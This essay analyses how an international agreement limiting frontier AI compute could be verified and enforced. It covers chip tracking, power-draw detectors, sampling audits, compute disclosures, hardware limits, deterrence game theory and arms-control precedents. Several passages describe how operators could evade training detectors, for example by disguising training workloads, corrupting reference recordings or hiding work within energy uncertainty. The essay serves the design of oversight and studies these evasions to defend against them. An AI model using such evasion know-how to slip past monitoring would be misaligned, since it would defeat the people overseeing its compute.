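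The leaks do not prove that a better system would fail. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes tracking chips and refusing transfers outside the regime by default. The American controls never included systematic tracking, and in 2026 BIS stopped refusing H200 transfers by default. If the new bills pass, the next few years will test tracking better.

To succeed, an agreement would also have to prevent much smaller leaks than export controls do. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is only about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and controls that leak this much can still preserve a large American lead. But a violator would need just one fortieth of those smuggled chips to reach an agreement's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

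The changes in American policy may be the most worrying precedent. The US government relaxed its rules several times, under pressure from a company with billions of dollars at stake and during delicate talks with China. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the United States extend its lead partly to gain leverage in negotiations, but a government that trades away controls for revenue or goodwill loses some of that leverage. An international agreement would face similar pressure in every country with a large AI industry.

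The November rule also depends on how customers use the chips, which nobody can establish by tracking them. Data centres need no licence if their Chinese customers use the chips only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see. ChinaTalk reports that the operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. BIS would have to determine whether that customer was using the chips to recommend videos or to train a model.

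## Could inspectors tell what the chips are used for?

Inspectors with free access to a data centre could probably recognise a large training run that nobody had tried to hide. If a government were hiding one, the inspectors would have to rely on methods that are still mostly designs and small laboratory tests. Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

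Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, because the same H100 can train a new model, run a model for customers or run experiments, and can switch between these tasks in seconds. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspectors' job at a known site into two parts. Inspectors must check that the operator's account of its work is true and that the work is allowed. They must also check that the chips did nothing else, which is usually harder because it means proving that something did not happen.

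### What a working chip gives away

The traffic between chips is one clue. Ordinary training produces heavy, regular traffic among thousands of chips. When chips run a finished model, they exchange data within a small group, and little except text leaves the group. Distributed training makes this difference less clear.

The contents of a chip's memory are better evidence. Only training changes the weights, so two snapshots taken an hour apart would usually distinguish training from inference, if the inspector could trust the software that took them. But the snapshots would expose the weights, which are the developer's most valuable secret. Of these sources, only the operator's logs record what a job was for, and they are the easiest to falsify.

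Power draw reveals less, but an inspector can measure it with equipment that the operator never touches. About once a second during a large training run, chips calculate and then wait while data moves between them, so their power draw rises and falls. In 2026, several groups tested whether a program could recognise training from such signals.

Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a program that detects training using the sensors built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature and how busy the chip is. Over five rounds, the researchers invented disguises for training and then improved the program to recognise them. Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a program that instead uses readings from a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. Both programs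 learned from examples of training, and both did worse against some disguises that those examples did not include.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's supply current during permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different, so the program needed no examples of training. It caught all 188 episodes of training he hid among ordinary inference, usually within three seconds. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter on the power supply of a whole data centre.

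| Test | Source of the readings | Undisguised training | Hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors inside nine models of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy across all work | 43 to 87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48 to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | Probe on one H200 | All five-second windows flagged | At least 99.9% of windows flagged |
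| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre meter | At least 96% detected in five minutes | At least 87% detected in a day |

The best disguise in the simulation was to vary the amount of work in each training step, which concealed up to 73% of five-minute observations without slowing the chips. But the model learned less from the same work, and in small experiments the operator needed 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If frontier models needed the same proportion of extra compute, a violator who would otherwise need 16,000 chips would need between 31,000 and 59,000 to stay hidden, and would have to get all of them past the registry.

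These results are encouraging, but they come from much easier conditions than an inspector would face. Kimpson trained a model with 168 million weights on a single chip, and he did not adapt his disguises to the detector. The detector was also easy to defeat by corrupting the reference recordings used to set its alarm threshold. When about 90 seconds of training got into the 28 minutes of recordings, it stopped detecting the best-hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the making of the reference recordings and later test the detector with training runs of their own.

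False alarms would be another problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many neighbouring chips raised alarms together, but Kimpson's experiment used only one chip, so it couldn't show how well that would work. Even a correct alarm would show only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an honest mistake.

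None of these measurements shows what the work is for. An AI agent may draw about the same power whether it is designing experiments or answering customers. Inspectors could still use power meters to enforce a ban on large training runs, but to enforce a cap on capabilities R&D they would need evidence about the content of the work.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Logs are much better evidence if inspectors can re-run some of the recorded work, as in Shavit's scheme for training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe a broader method, called compute accounting, in which the operator records every job. The operator can give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short number that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. This commits the operator to its records before it knows which jobs the inspectors will check.

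The inspectors choose some jobs at random, and the operator supplies the code, data and starting weights for part of each one. A computer that both sides trust repeats that part and compares the result with the record. If 1% of the logged jobs are false and the inspectors check 300, the chance that they pick at least one false job is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This assumes that re-running a false job always exposes it. If re-running exposes it only half the time, the chance of catching one falls to 78%.

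Inspectors should also sample by computing time rather than by entry, because a six-month training run could be a single entry among a million. Suppose a company has a million H100s and uses 16,000 of them for a secret run of 10^26 FLOP. The run takes 1.6% of the company's compute, so a sample of 300 chip-hours has a 99% chance of including some of it. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 160 chips takes only 0.016%, so the same sample would have a 5% chance of including any of it. Inspectors would need to check about 19,000 chip-hours for a 95% chance.

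Inspectors who sample the log can't find work on chips that were never in it. A company could honestly log the work of 95,000 chips and train a forbidden model on another 5,000. Every logged job would be real, so the inspectors would find nothing wrong however many they checked. Lifland therefore says that auditors have to verify the work they can see and also confirm that there is no hidden work.

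For the second check, inspectors need their own count of the chips. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million of them, or 8%. Once inspectors have accounted for more than 92% of the hours, too few remain for the run. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, they have to account for more than 99.92%. They also have to check time when the chips are supposedly idle. The example disclosure by Larsen and Dean puts 7% of compute in that category, which at this site would be nearly enough for the 10^26 FLOP run.

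A power meter might seem to solve this, since every calculation uses energy. The difficulty is that the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. If an honest operation might cost anywhere between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, the operator can do the declared work at 1 unit per operation and use the other half unit for secret work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, express the limit as

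hidden operations ≤ [(e₂ − e₁) × declared operations + s] / e₃

Here e₁ and e₂ are the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared operation, e₃ is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and s is the uncertainty in the energy used for cooling and other overheads. The hidden work must also fit into the time when the chip isn't doing declared work.

On Nvidia A100 chips, power readings alone could, in the worst case, miss hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a simpler number format, which the chip processes twice as fast. With one deliberately deceptive schedule, the researchers could hide at least 41%. The upper bound fell to 5.9% when the inspector could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the operator's choices were most strictly limited. Power readings are therefore much more useful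 combined with re-running than alone.

When an inspector re-runs training, the result may not exactly match an honest operator's, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and the differences build up. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a solution. The developer trains with extra precision, rounds the intermediate results and tells the inspector which way it rounded in doubtful cases. With this method, three different Nvidia chips produced identical results when training each of two models. The larger model had 117 million weights, while today's leading models are thousands of times larger.

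### Building verification into the hardware

Chips could also provide evidence of their own use through attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Nvidia's "Confidential Computing" feature already does something similar to protect customers' data. Baker and colleagues think that security features in the chips could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of how the chips are used. But a government also has to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and China and the United States have little reason to trust each other's chip companies, such as Huawei and Nvidia. Chips without adequate security might have to be replaced. Replacing 100,000 chips would cost about $3.5 billion at the H100 server price in the Earthmade smuggling case, which was about $35,000 a chip.

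Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes, requires less trust. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips. A group that serves 250,000 pieces of text a second, at four bytes each, needs to send only one megabyte a second. At that speed, sending an uncompressed update for a model with a trillion weights, which is about two terabytes, would take 23 days. The group could therefore answer customers but could hardly take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart expect the limits to need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. Scher and colleagues included such limits in MIRI's draft treaty, along with possible limits on the speed of the chips themselves.

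How well this works depends on the training threshold. At 40% of their rated speed, 128 H100s would take about 60 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only seven and a half months to perform 10^24. Under MIRI's threshold, the inspectors would need smaller groups or a way to check what happens inside each one. The links would also not stop the chips from running AI agents that do research.

A secure enclosure is a more ambitious addition. In a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a separate processor sits beside the AI chip, saves snapshots of the chip's memory and can control which other chips it communicates with. Both sides would examine the processor's design. If someone tried to open the casing around the hardware, the casing would destroy the chip. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years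 and then add it to existing chips.

The evidence since then suggests that this kind of equipment is not ready. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures among the equipment that had to be designed and manufactured. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in a version of their power-draw paper dated November 2026 that tamper-resistant readings from inside a chip, and monitoring software that could prove it was genuine, did not yet exist. Inspectors would need both before they could use Rahman and Tajdari's method against the owner of the chips.

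Inspectors could also record the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that copy the traffic between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses one obstacle, the risk that neither side trusts the other's processors to make the record. The paper leaves open how inspectors would decide whether the recorded work followed the rules.

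### Auditors, interviews and whistleblowers

Human inspectors could gather much of the evidence. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors stationed at AI companies and data centres could make it extremely difficult to train a model unnoticed by questioning staff, examining hardware and having AI systems search company records. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven rely on inspectors on site to check what chips are doing, while only four rely on monitoring equipment in or around the chips.

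These methods have precedents in nuclear inspections and banking, and they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but note that their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 100 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only ten people know, as might happen where AI agents do most of the research, the chance falls to 18%.

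Events at OpenAI show how fragile this kind of evidence can be. In October 2026, the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. A state that wanted to hide a violation could threaten its people with much worse than dismissal.

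Interviews and audits can reveal a project's purpose, which the physical signals cannot. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests a similar check for AI agents, using software that searches their instructions and output for forbidden research. This check would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster, because a violator needs relatively few chips to run a finished model.

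Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent ones: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, a violator would escape all six once in 64 attempts on average. In practice, they can fail together, because a small and loyal team weakens both interviews and whistleblowing, and an incomplete list of chips undermines all the equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that determined violators could get around the technical methods until research has advanced considerably.

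### Compute disclosures and audits

The most detailed plan for checking how AI companies use their chips is verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), which Larsen and Dean describe in four steps.

**Logging.** The company records every job in a database, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For each research job, it also records the code and data, any AI agent that launched the job and any other jobs the job started. For inference, it records the model, the amount of text, whether the results are later used in training and, where possible, a transcript.

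**Classification.** The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. Then AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle. In the example disclosure, the result looks like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
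| Serving customers, never used for training | 19% |
| Serving customers, later used for training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company publishes these shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, any unresolved discrepancies and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other R&D" category so that outsiders can judge whether they belong there. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, then quickly move it to a document where false statements carry serious legal penalties, such as the company's financial reports.

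An outside auditor checks the disclosure. The auditor has to establish that the logged work matches the published shares and that the company uses no other compute.

The example is close to what is known about one real company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least 66% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving customers. But these are shares of spending, not chip-hours, and the filing does not separate capabilities research from safety research, a distinction a cap would require.

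The 30 published projects would be a good check on large-scale misreporting. If 10% of the compute in the "other R&D" category actually went to capabilities work, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 is a capabilities project. If the share is 1%, the chance falls to 26%. Recognising a capabilities project from its description is harder, especially when the work also makes a model safer.

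Larsen and Dean acknowledge loopholes. A company might use somebody else's compute, or label capabilities work as something more innocent. They worry especially about these two because a company could do either without anyone deliberately lying. Staff might also deceive their own executives.

They do not expect their basic method to withstand determined cheating, but argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. This figure comes from their own analysis of a proposed system, and a trial audit would be much stronger evidence. The estimate can be right only if auditors know about nearly all the chips a company uses, including rented ones, and can reliably classify ambiguous research. The 5.9% in Kimpson and colleagues' experiment is a limit on hidden calculations on A100 chips under strict conditions, not on mislabelled projects, so it does not support the 6% estimate.

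If the error really is 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap on capabilities R&D could be using 21%. That is 40% more than the cap allows, but only a third of the 64% in the example, so the cap would still slow the company down considerably. The same error would be disastrous for a FLOP threshold, because 6% of a year's compute at a company with a million H100s is enough for seven secret runs of 10^26 FLOP.

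American AI companies may soon have auditors, though probably not to check what their chips are used for. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor by the end of December 2026 and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). In that statement, the auditors' job is to check the models' safety, and there is no mention of how companies divide their compute. CNBC reports that nobody had settled who would pay such evaluators or how much access they would have.

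### The conflict with secrecy

To be convinced, an inspector often needs the evidence that the operator most wants to hide. Re-running a training job requires the code, data and weights, which a rival could use to copy the model. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it.

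The proposed solution combines verification equipment in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have checked. The equipment would record evidence about the chips' work. The shared data centre would test that evidence, and the inspectors would learn whether the work complied, without seeing the code or the weights. Each government would have to be confident that the other had not hidden anything in the building, the chips or the software.

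Simple sensors reveal less, but they can still expose sensitive information. Kimpson and colleagues mention earlier research in which observers worked out a model's structure from a chip's magnetic emissions. The owner of a military data centre might therefore worry about a foreign inspectors' power meter even if it recorded no text. MIRI's draft treaty would allow different methods at different sites, depending partly on how sensitive each site is for national security. That makes the treaty easier to accept, but a government that wanted to cheat would do so at the sites with the lightest checks.

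Companies also have to protect their customers' secrets, and some customer contracts require the AI company to keep no transcripts. VCAD would still log how much text these customers processed, but an auditor could not later read the conversations to check that they were really customer work. The more a company relies on such contracts, the more the auditor would have to infer from accounts and payment records.

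Inspectors could protect secrets by checking only totals, such as the overall split between training and inference. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a system for rival states, warns that this would probably not be enough. The split could look normal even if a company used most of its inference to automate research on its next model.

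### Time and money

Scher and Thiergart said in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined would need years of research before use. Since then, researchers have tested power probes on individual chips, simulated meters for whole data centres and developed programs that recognise training on servers with up to eight chips. A working system would still need trials on thousands of chips, equipment that both governments trust, and attempts to defeat it by experts with an intelligence agency's resources. Harack and colleagues' five years is a reasonable guess for this remaining work, but it assumes serious effort and should be counted from when that effort begins.

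The running costs look modest beside what AI companies already spend. Anthropic's compute cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, so re-running 1% of its work would cost about $90 million every six months at the same prices. A random sample could be much smaller than 1%. It would cost far more to build the shared data centre, fit equipment to millions of chips and replace those that cannot be made secure. Governments could avoid some of these costs by starting with the largest sites.

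Some of the work could begin without a treaty. Baker and colleagues call for research funding, pilot projects at companies and contests in which experts try to defeat the methods. Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up the development of verification technology to make an agreement possible between governments that distrust each other. VCAD could be one of the pilots, since an American company can try it with an auditor it already trusts.

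If governments wanted an agreement sooner, they would have to give inspectors more access to make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections can often replace the more advanced methods. The rule would also have to be simple. Inspectors with cameras and power meters could confirm that a data centre had been switched off, and they could make very large training runs impractical by keeping the links between groups of chips slow. They could not yet reliably enforce a limit on research while the same chips continued to serve customers.

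## Why would states join, and what would deter cheating?

A state has a reason to join a compute regime if it expects to do better under a verified limit than in a race, and to comply if it would lose more by cheating than it could gain. Both calculations depend mainly on how dangerous the state thinks the race is and how confident it is of winning. In early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government was offering to limit its own compute.

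### When both sides prefer a limit

Suppose two states each choose between racing towards more capable AI and limiting its development. All the numbers here are illustrative. Each state gives a value of 100 to a future in which both are secure and neither dominates. Winning a lasting advantage is worth 150, living under a rival that has one is worth 30, and a catastrophe is worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe 30% of the time, and a limit that both sides observe 10% of the time. A state whose chance of winning is q then expects

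value of racing = 0.7 × [150q + 30(1 − q)]

The mutual limit is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. A race between equals, with q at 50%, is worth 63 to each side. Assume that a side racing alone wins 95% of the time and that the risk of catastrophe is the same as when both race.

| | State B limits | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A limits** | A gets 90, B gets 90 | A gets 25, B gets 101 |
| **State A races** | A gets 101, B gets 25 | A gets 63, B gets 63 |

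The states face a prisoner's dilemma: both prefer the mutual limit to the mutual race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing gives a state a payoff of 101 instead of 90 if the other limits itself, and 63 instead of 25 if the other races. Verification can help both states keep to the limit because each can make its own restraint conditional on evidence of the other's.

A state that expects to win the race may refuse even a perfectly verified limit. In this example, a state with a 90% chance of winning expects a payoff of 97 from racing and 90 from the limit, and it does better by racing whenever its chance is above 82%. Each government relies on its own estimate of its chances, and the two estimates need not add up to 100%. If each side believes it has an 85% chance, both will refuse, although at least one of them must be wrong.

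An essay in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and foreign policy, reaches a similar conclusion about a milder agreement, in which the two countries would only declare and monitor large training runs. Both could want warning of each other's runs if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If the leading country did expect a monopoly, it would have no incentive to take part, because giving warning would weaken its advantage.

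The follower might be able to compensate the leader for accepting the limit. In the example, a leader with a 90% chance of winning loses about 7 points by accepting it, while the follower gains about 61. The follower could offer trade concessions or accept an agreement that lets the leader keep more compute. The leader would then have to trust the follower to honor these terms after the lead had gone.

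Beliefs about the danger can matter more than any of this. If a race ended in catastrophe half the time, even a state certain of winning would expect a payoff of only 75 and would prefer the limit. Once the risk passes 37.5%, a state can expect to be worse off if it cheats, even if nobody would ever notice, because it risks its own survival. Each state would then need only assurance that the other was also holding back. If a race were no riskier than a limit, at 10%, the break-even point would fall from 82% to 58%, and many more leaders would refuse. Research that convinced both governments of the danger could therefore make an agreement easier to sign and enforce.

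### How much detection is enough?

Let G be what a state gains by cheating if nobody responds, D the chance that the others detect it in time, and C everything their response takes away from the violator. Cheating does not pay if

D × C > G

In the example, a state that secretly races while the other keeps to the limits raises its expected value from 90 to 101, so G is about 11. If the other side responds by racing too, the violator falls from 101 to 63, so C is about 38. To deter cheating, the chance of timely detection then has to exceed 11/38, or 29%. Sanctions worth another 20 points would lower that threshold to 19%. Inspectors can therefore miss most violations and still deter cheating, as long as the ones they catch reliably bring a response.

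The threat of resuming the race deters only a state that already wanted the limit. A leading state with a 90% chance of winning loses just 4 points when its rival resumes the race, because it preferred the race anyway. Even certain detection would not deter it without a further punishment worth about 7 points. If a government joins under pressure, or becomes more confident of winning after it joins, the other states need a heavier penalty than resuming the race.

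Detection also has to come early enough to leave time to confirm the violation, agree on a response and carry it out within the breakout time. A violator with 16,000 H100s needs about six months for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose inspectors have a 15% chance of discovering it each month, another illustrative figure. If the response takes two months, only discoveries in the first four months come in time, and D is 1 − 0.85^4, or 48%. That is above the 29% required for deterrence by matching. If the response takes five months, D falls to 15%, which is too low. The longest delay that meets the requirement is about three months. A violator with 48,000 chips would finish in two months, so even a two-month response would come too late.

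The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was based on the same reasoning. The Obama administration said the deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it needed to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year, long enough for other governments to react. Destroying chips would lengthen breakout time under a compute regime, but the states that complied would then need longer to match a violator. To save time, they could agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond, as War on the Rocks suggests.

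### From export bans to force

MIRI's draft treaty would enforce its limits by restricting exports of AI chips and the inputs for making them, applying pressure such as sanctions and visa bans, and, if needed, disrupting the development of superintelligence. It would also reward members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. That is plausible for a country that imports all its chips. A violation by the United States or China would be much harder to deter, since no stronger coalition could force either to comply.

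A ban on exporting chips and chipmaking equipment would not affect the chips a violator already has, so it can't stop a six-month breakout. It can make further expansion harder in later years, and at present that threat deters China more than the United States. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were probably still many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The threat will weaken as China's own industry grows, so an agreement that China kept mainly to preserve its access to foreign chips would become less stable every year. If the United States were the violator, Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips and lithography machines, but both rely on American military support.

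The standard study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34% of 204 cases. They worked about half the time when the aim was a modest change of policy, but only about 30% of the time when it was a major one. The political scientist Robert Pape (1997) re-examined an earlier edition, which had counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five. Giving up a frontier AI programme would be a major change, and sanctions often take years to hurt. Still, these rates probably understate the deterrent value of sanctions, because a threat that works never has to be carried out and so can be missing from the count.

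A state can threaten to resume development if its rival cheats. The threat is credible because carrying it out would serve the state's own interests. In the game, a state facing a racing rival gets 63 by racing and 25 by holding back. But carrying out the threat would end the agreement and expose both countries, and everyone else, to the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

**Sabotage.** In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed a form of deterrence based on sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project, starting with covert cyberattacks that degrade training runs and going as far as physical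 attacks on data centres. The strategy needs no treaty, because each state acts to protect itself. To avoid accidental war, governments would explain in advance which steps they might take, and would build data centres away from cities.

Their analogy with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but under the sabotage strategy a state has to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone, based on intelligence that may be wrong. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND doubted that threats to attack another great power's AI projects would be credible, given the danger of escalation. David Abecassis, who later worked on MIRI's draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer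 red lines, drawn early enough for a rival to act. A compute regime could provide such lines, because a training run above an agreed threshold is a much clearer violation than a "bid for dominance", and inspectors might notice it sooner than spies would.

Sabotage can also be too weak. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them. A cyberattack that corrupted a training run might similarly delay the violator by some weeks before it restarted from a saved copy.

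Threats of military force are more credible against weaker states than between China and the United States, though force does harm in either case. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. An attack on Chinese or American data centres would risk war between nuclear powers, and that risk counts against the regime. A government that doubted its rival would take that risk would not be deterred. The credible responses between these two countries are therefore matching the violator's buildup and applying economic pressure, perhaps with covert sabotage.

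### What arms control shows

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. As War on the Rocks recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave foreigners opportunities to spy. The two sides disagreed about other issues too, including how to carry out the inspections, and the negotiations for a complete ban failed. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that outsiders most needed inspections to detect.

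The three and the seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of technical calculation. Negotiators on compute would face similar disputes over how many data centres to visit and how much unexplained computing time to tolerate. Better detectors can narrow such disputes but not settle them.

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is so rare because inspections can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Missile silos are relatively easy to monitor because they are large, fixed and recognisable from outside. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or pathogens, which makes biological weapons much harder to monitor, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent verification system. Compute falls in between, because large clusters are easy to see but mix civilian and military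 work. Inspecting one could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

In the game, if inspections exposed secrets worth 5 points to each side, the limit would be worth 85 and the break-even chance of winning would fall from 82% to 76%. AI could increase this loss, because a rival can store today's inspection data and analyse it with tomorrow's systems. The essay therefore argues that improving one part of verification can make another part worse, because better analysis finds more violations but also extracts more secrets. It proposes designing inspections so that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected state can check what the inspectors kept. It is still unproven whether anyone can do this for frontier compute against a determined state.

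The record of the International Atomic Energy Agency shows that detection and response can fail separately:

- **Iraq** ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while the agency was inspecting its declared nuclear material. Inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency later obtained broader rights of access.
- **North Korea** made its first full declaration in 1992, and inspectors found discrepancies within months. It refused a special inspection in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
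- **Iran** had been building secret enrichment facilities that an opposition group exposed in 2002. The agency's board formally found it in non-compliance in 2005, and UN sanctions began at the end of 2006.
- **Libya** gave up a secret weapons programme in 2003 after negotiating with Britain and the United States. The agency had not discovered it.

Inspectors detected North Korea's violations quickly, and other governments then had thirteen years to act before its first nuclear test. UN sanctions on Iran came four years after its nuclear program was exposed. A compute regime with a breakout time of six months would fail if responses took this long. It would need a response that began almost automatically, which governments dislike because they want to decide for themselves whether to risk a crisis.

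The overall nuclear record is better than this list of cheats suggests. About 185 countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and North Korea is the only one known to have built them since. But most of the others never tried, so their compliance shows little about what the treaty prevented. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that compliance statistics in general have this problem, because treaties often require little more than states would have done anyway. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and concluded that, outside trade and finance, treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended results. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve this. A limit on frontier AI would be demanding, so high compliance with undemanding treaties is poor evidence that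 states would comply with it.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect the bargain. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equally vulnerable. A second country can restore a rough balance by building its own bomb, but it might have no way to counter a lasting monopoly on superintelligence. Another difference is that algorithmic progress erodes any fixed compute limit. But one difference favours an agreement on AI. A state that secretly trains a dangerous AI system could be the first to lose control to it, a danger that a state secretly building a bomb has little reason to fear.

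### How China would carry out a treaty

Some treaty plans rely on politically independent regulators, which China does not have. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, includes a twenty-year moratorium on the most dangerous systems and gives national regulators the power to halt training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. It calls for these regulators to have adequate independence from political decisions. Chinese regulators answer to the government and the Communist Party, and they tend to enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow political priorities. They could not be expected to stop a company that the leadership wanted to continue.

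China's leadership might also fail to enforce an agreement it sincerely wanted. Much enforcement in China falls to local officials, whose careers benefit from growth and investment. During the air-pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. That changed when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. Officials in a province with a prized AI company or data centre would have similar reasons to warn it before an inspection or to accept false records.

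A treaty with China is still possible despite these objections, but it would need a different design. China's civil nuclear industry already accepts some international inspections and works with national agencies that are competent but not politically independent. A compute regime could likewise rely on foreign inspectors at the sites and central teams that bypass the provinces, and could use the Party committees inside companies to pass on orders from the top. It would also need a graduated response to violations. If a company cheated against Beijing's wishes, an immediate return to racing would punish a government that might have been willing to shut the project down. The other parties should therefore first demand that China stop the training run within days and admit inspectors, and take harsher measures if the government refuses.

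The American system has a different weakness, because a president who signed a compute treaty would first need domestic law to carry it out. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI companies signed in September 2026, gives Washington no power to stop a training run and leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. It states only that they "believe each company should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, points out that nobody can violate a statement of belief. The accord's firmest promise, that the companies "will meet regularly", concerns standards and best practices.

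### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US and China have begun talking about AI, mostly about accidents and misuse. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The first session took place in September as part of the regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it.

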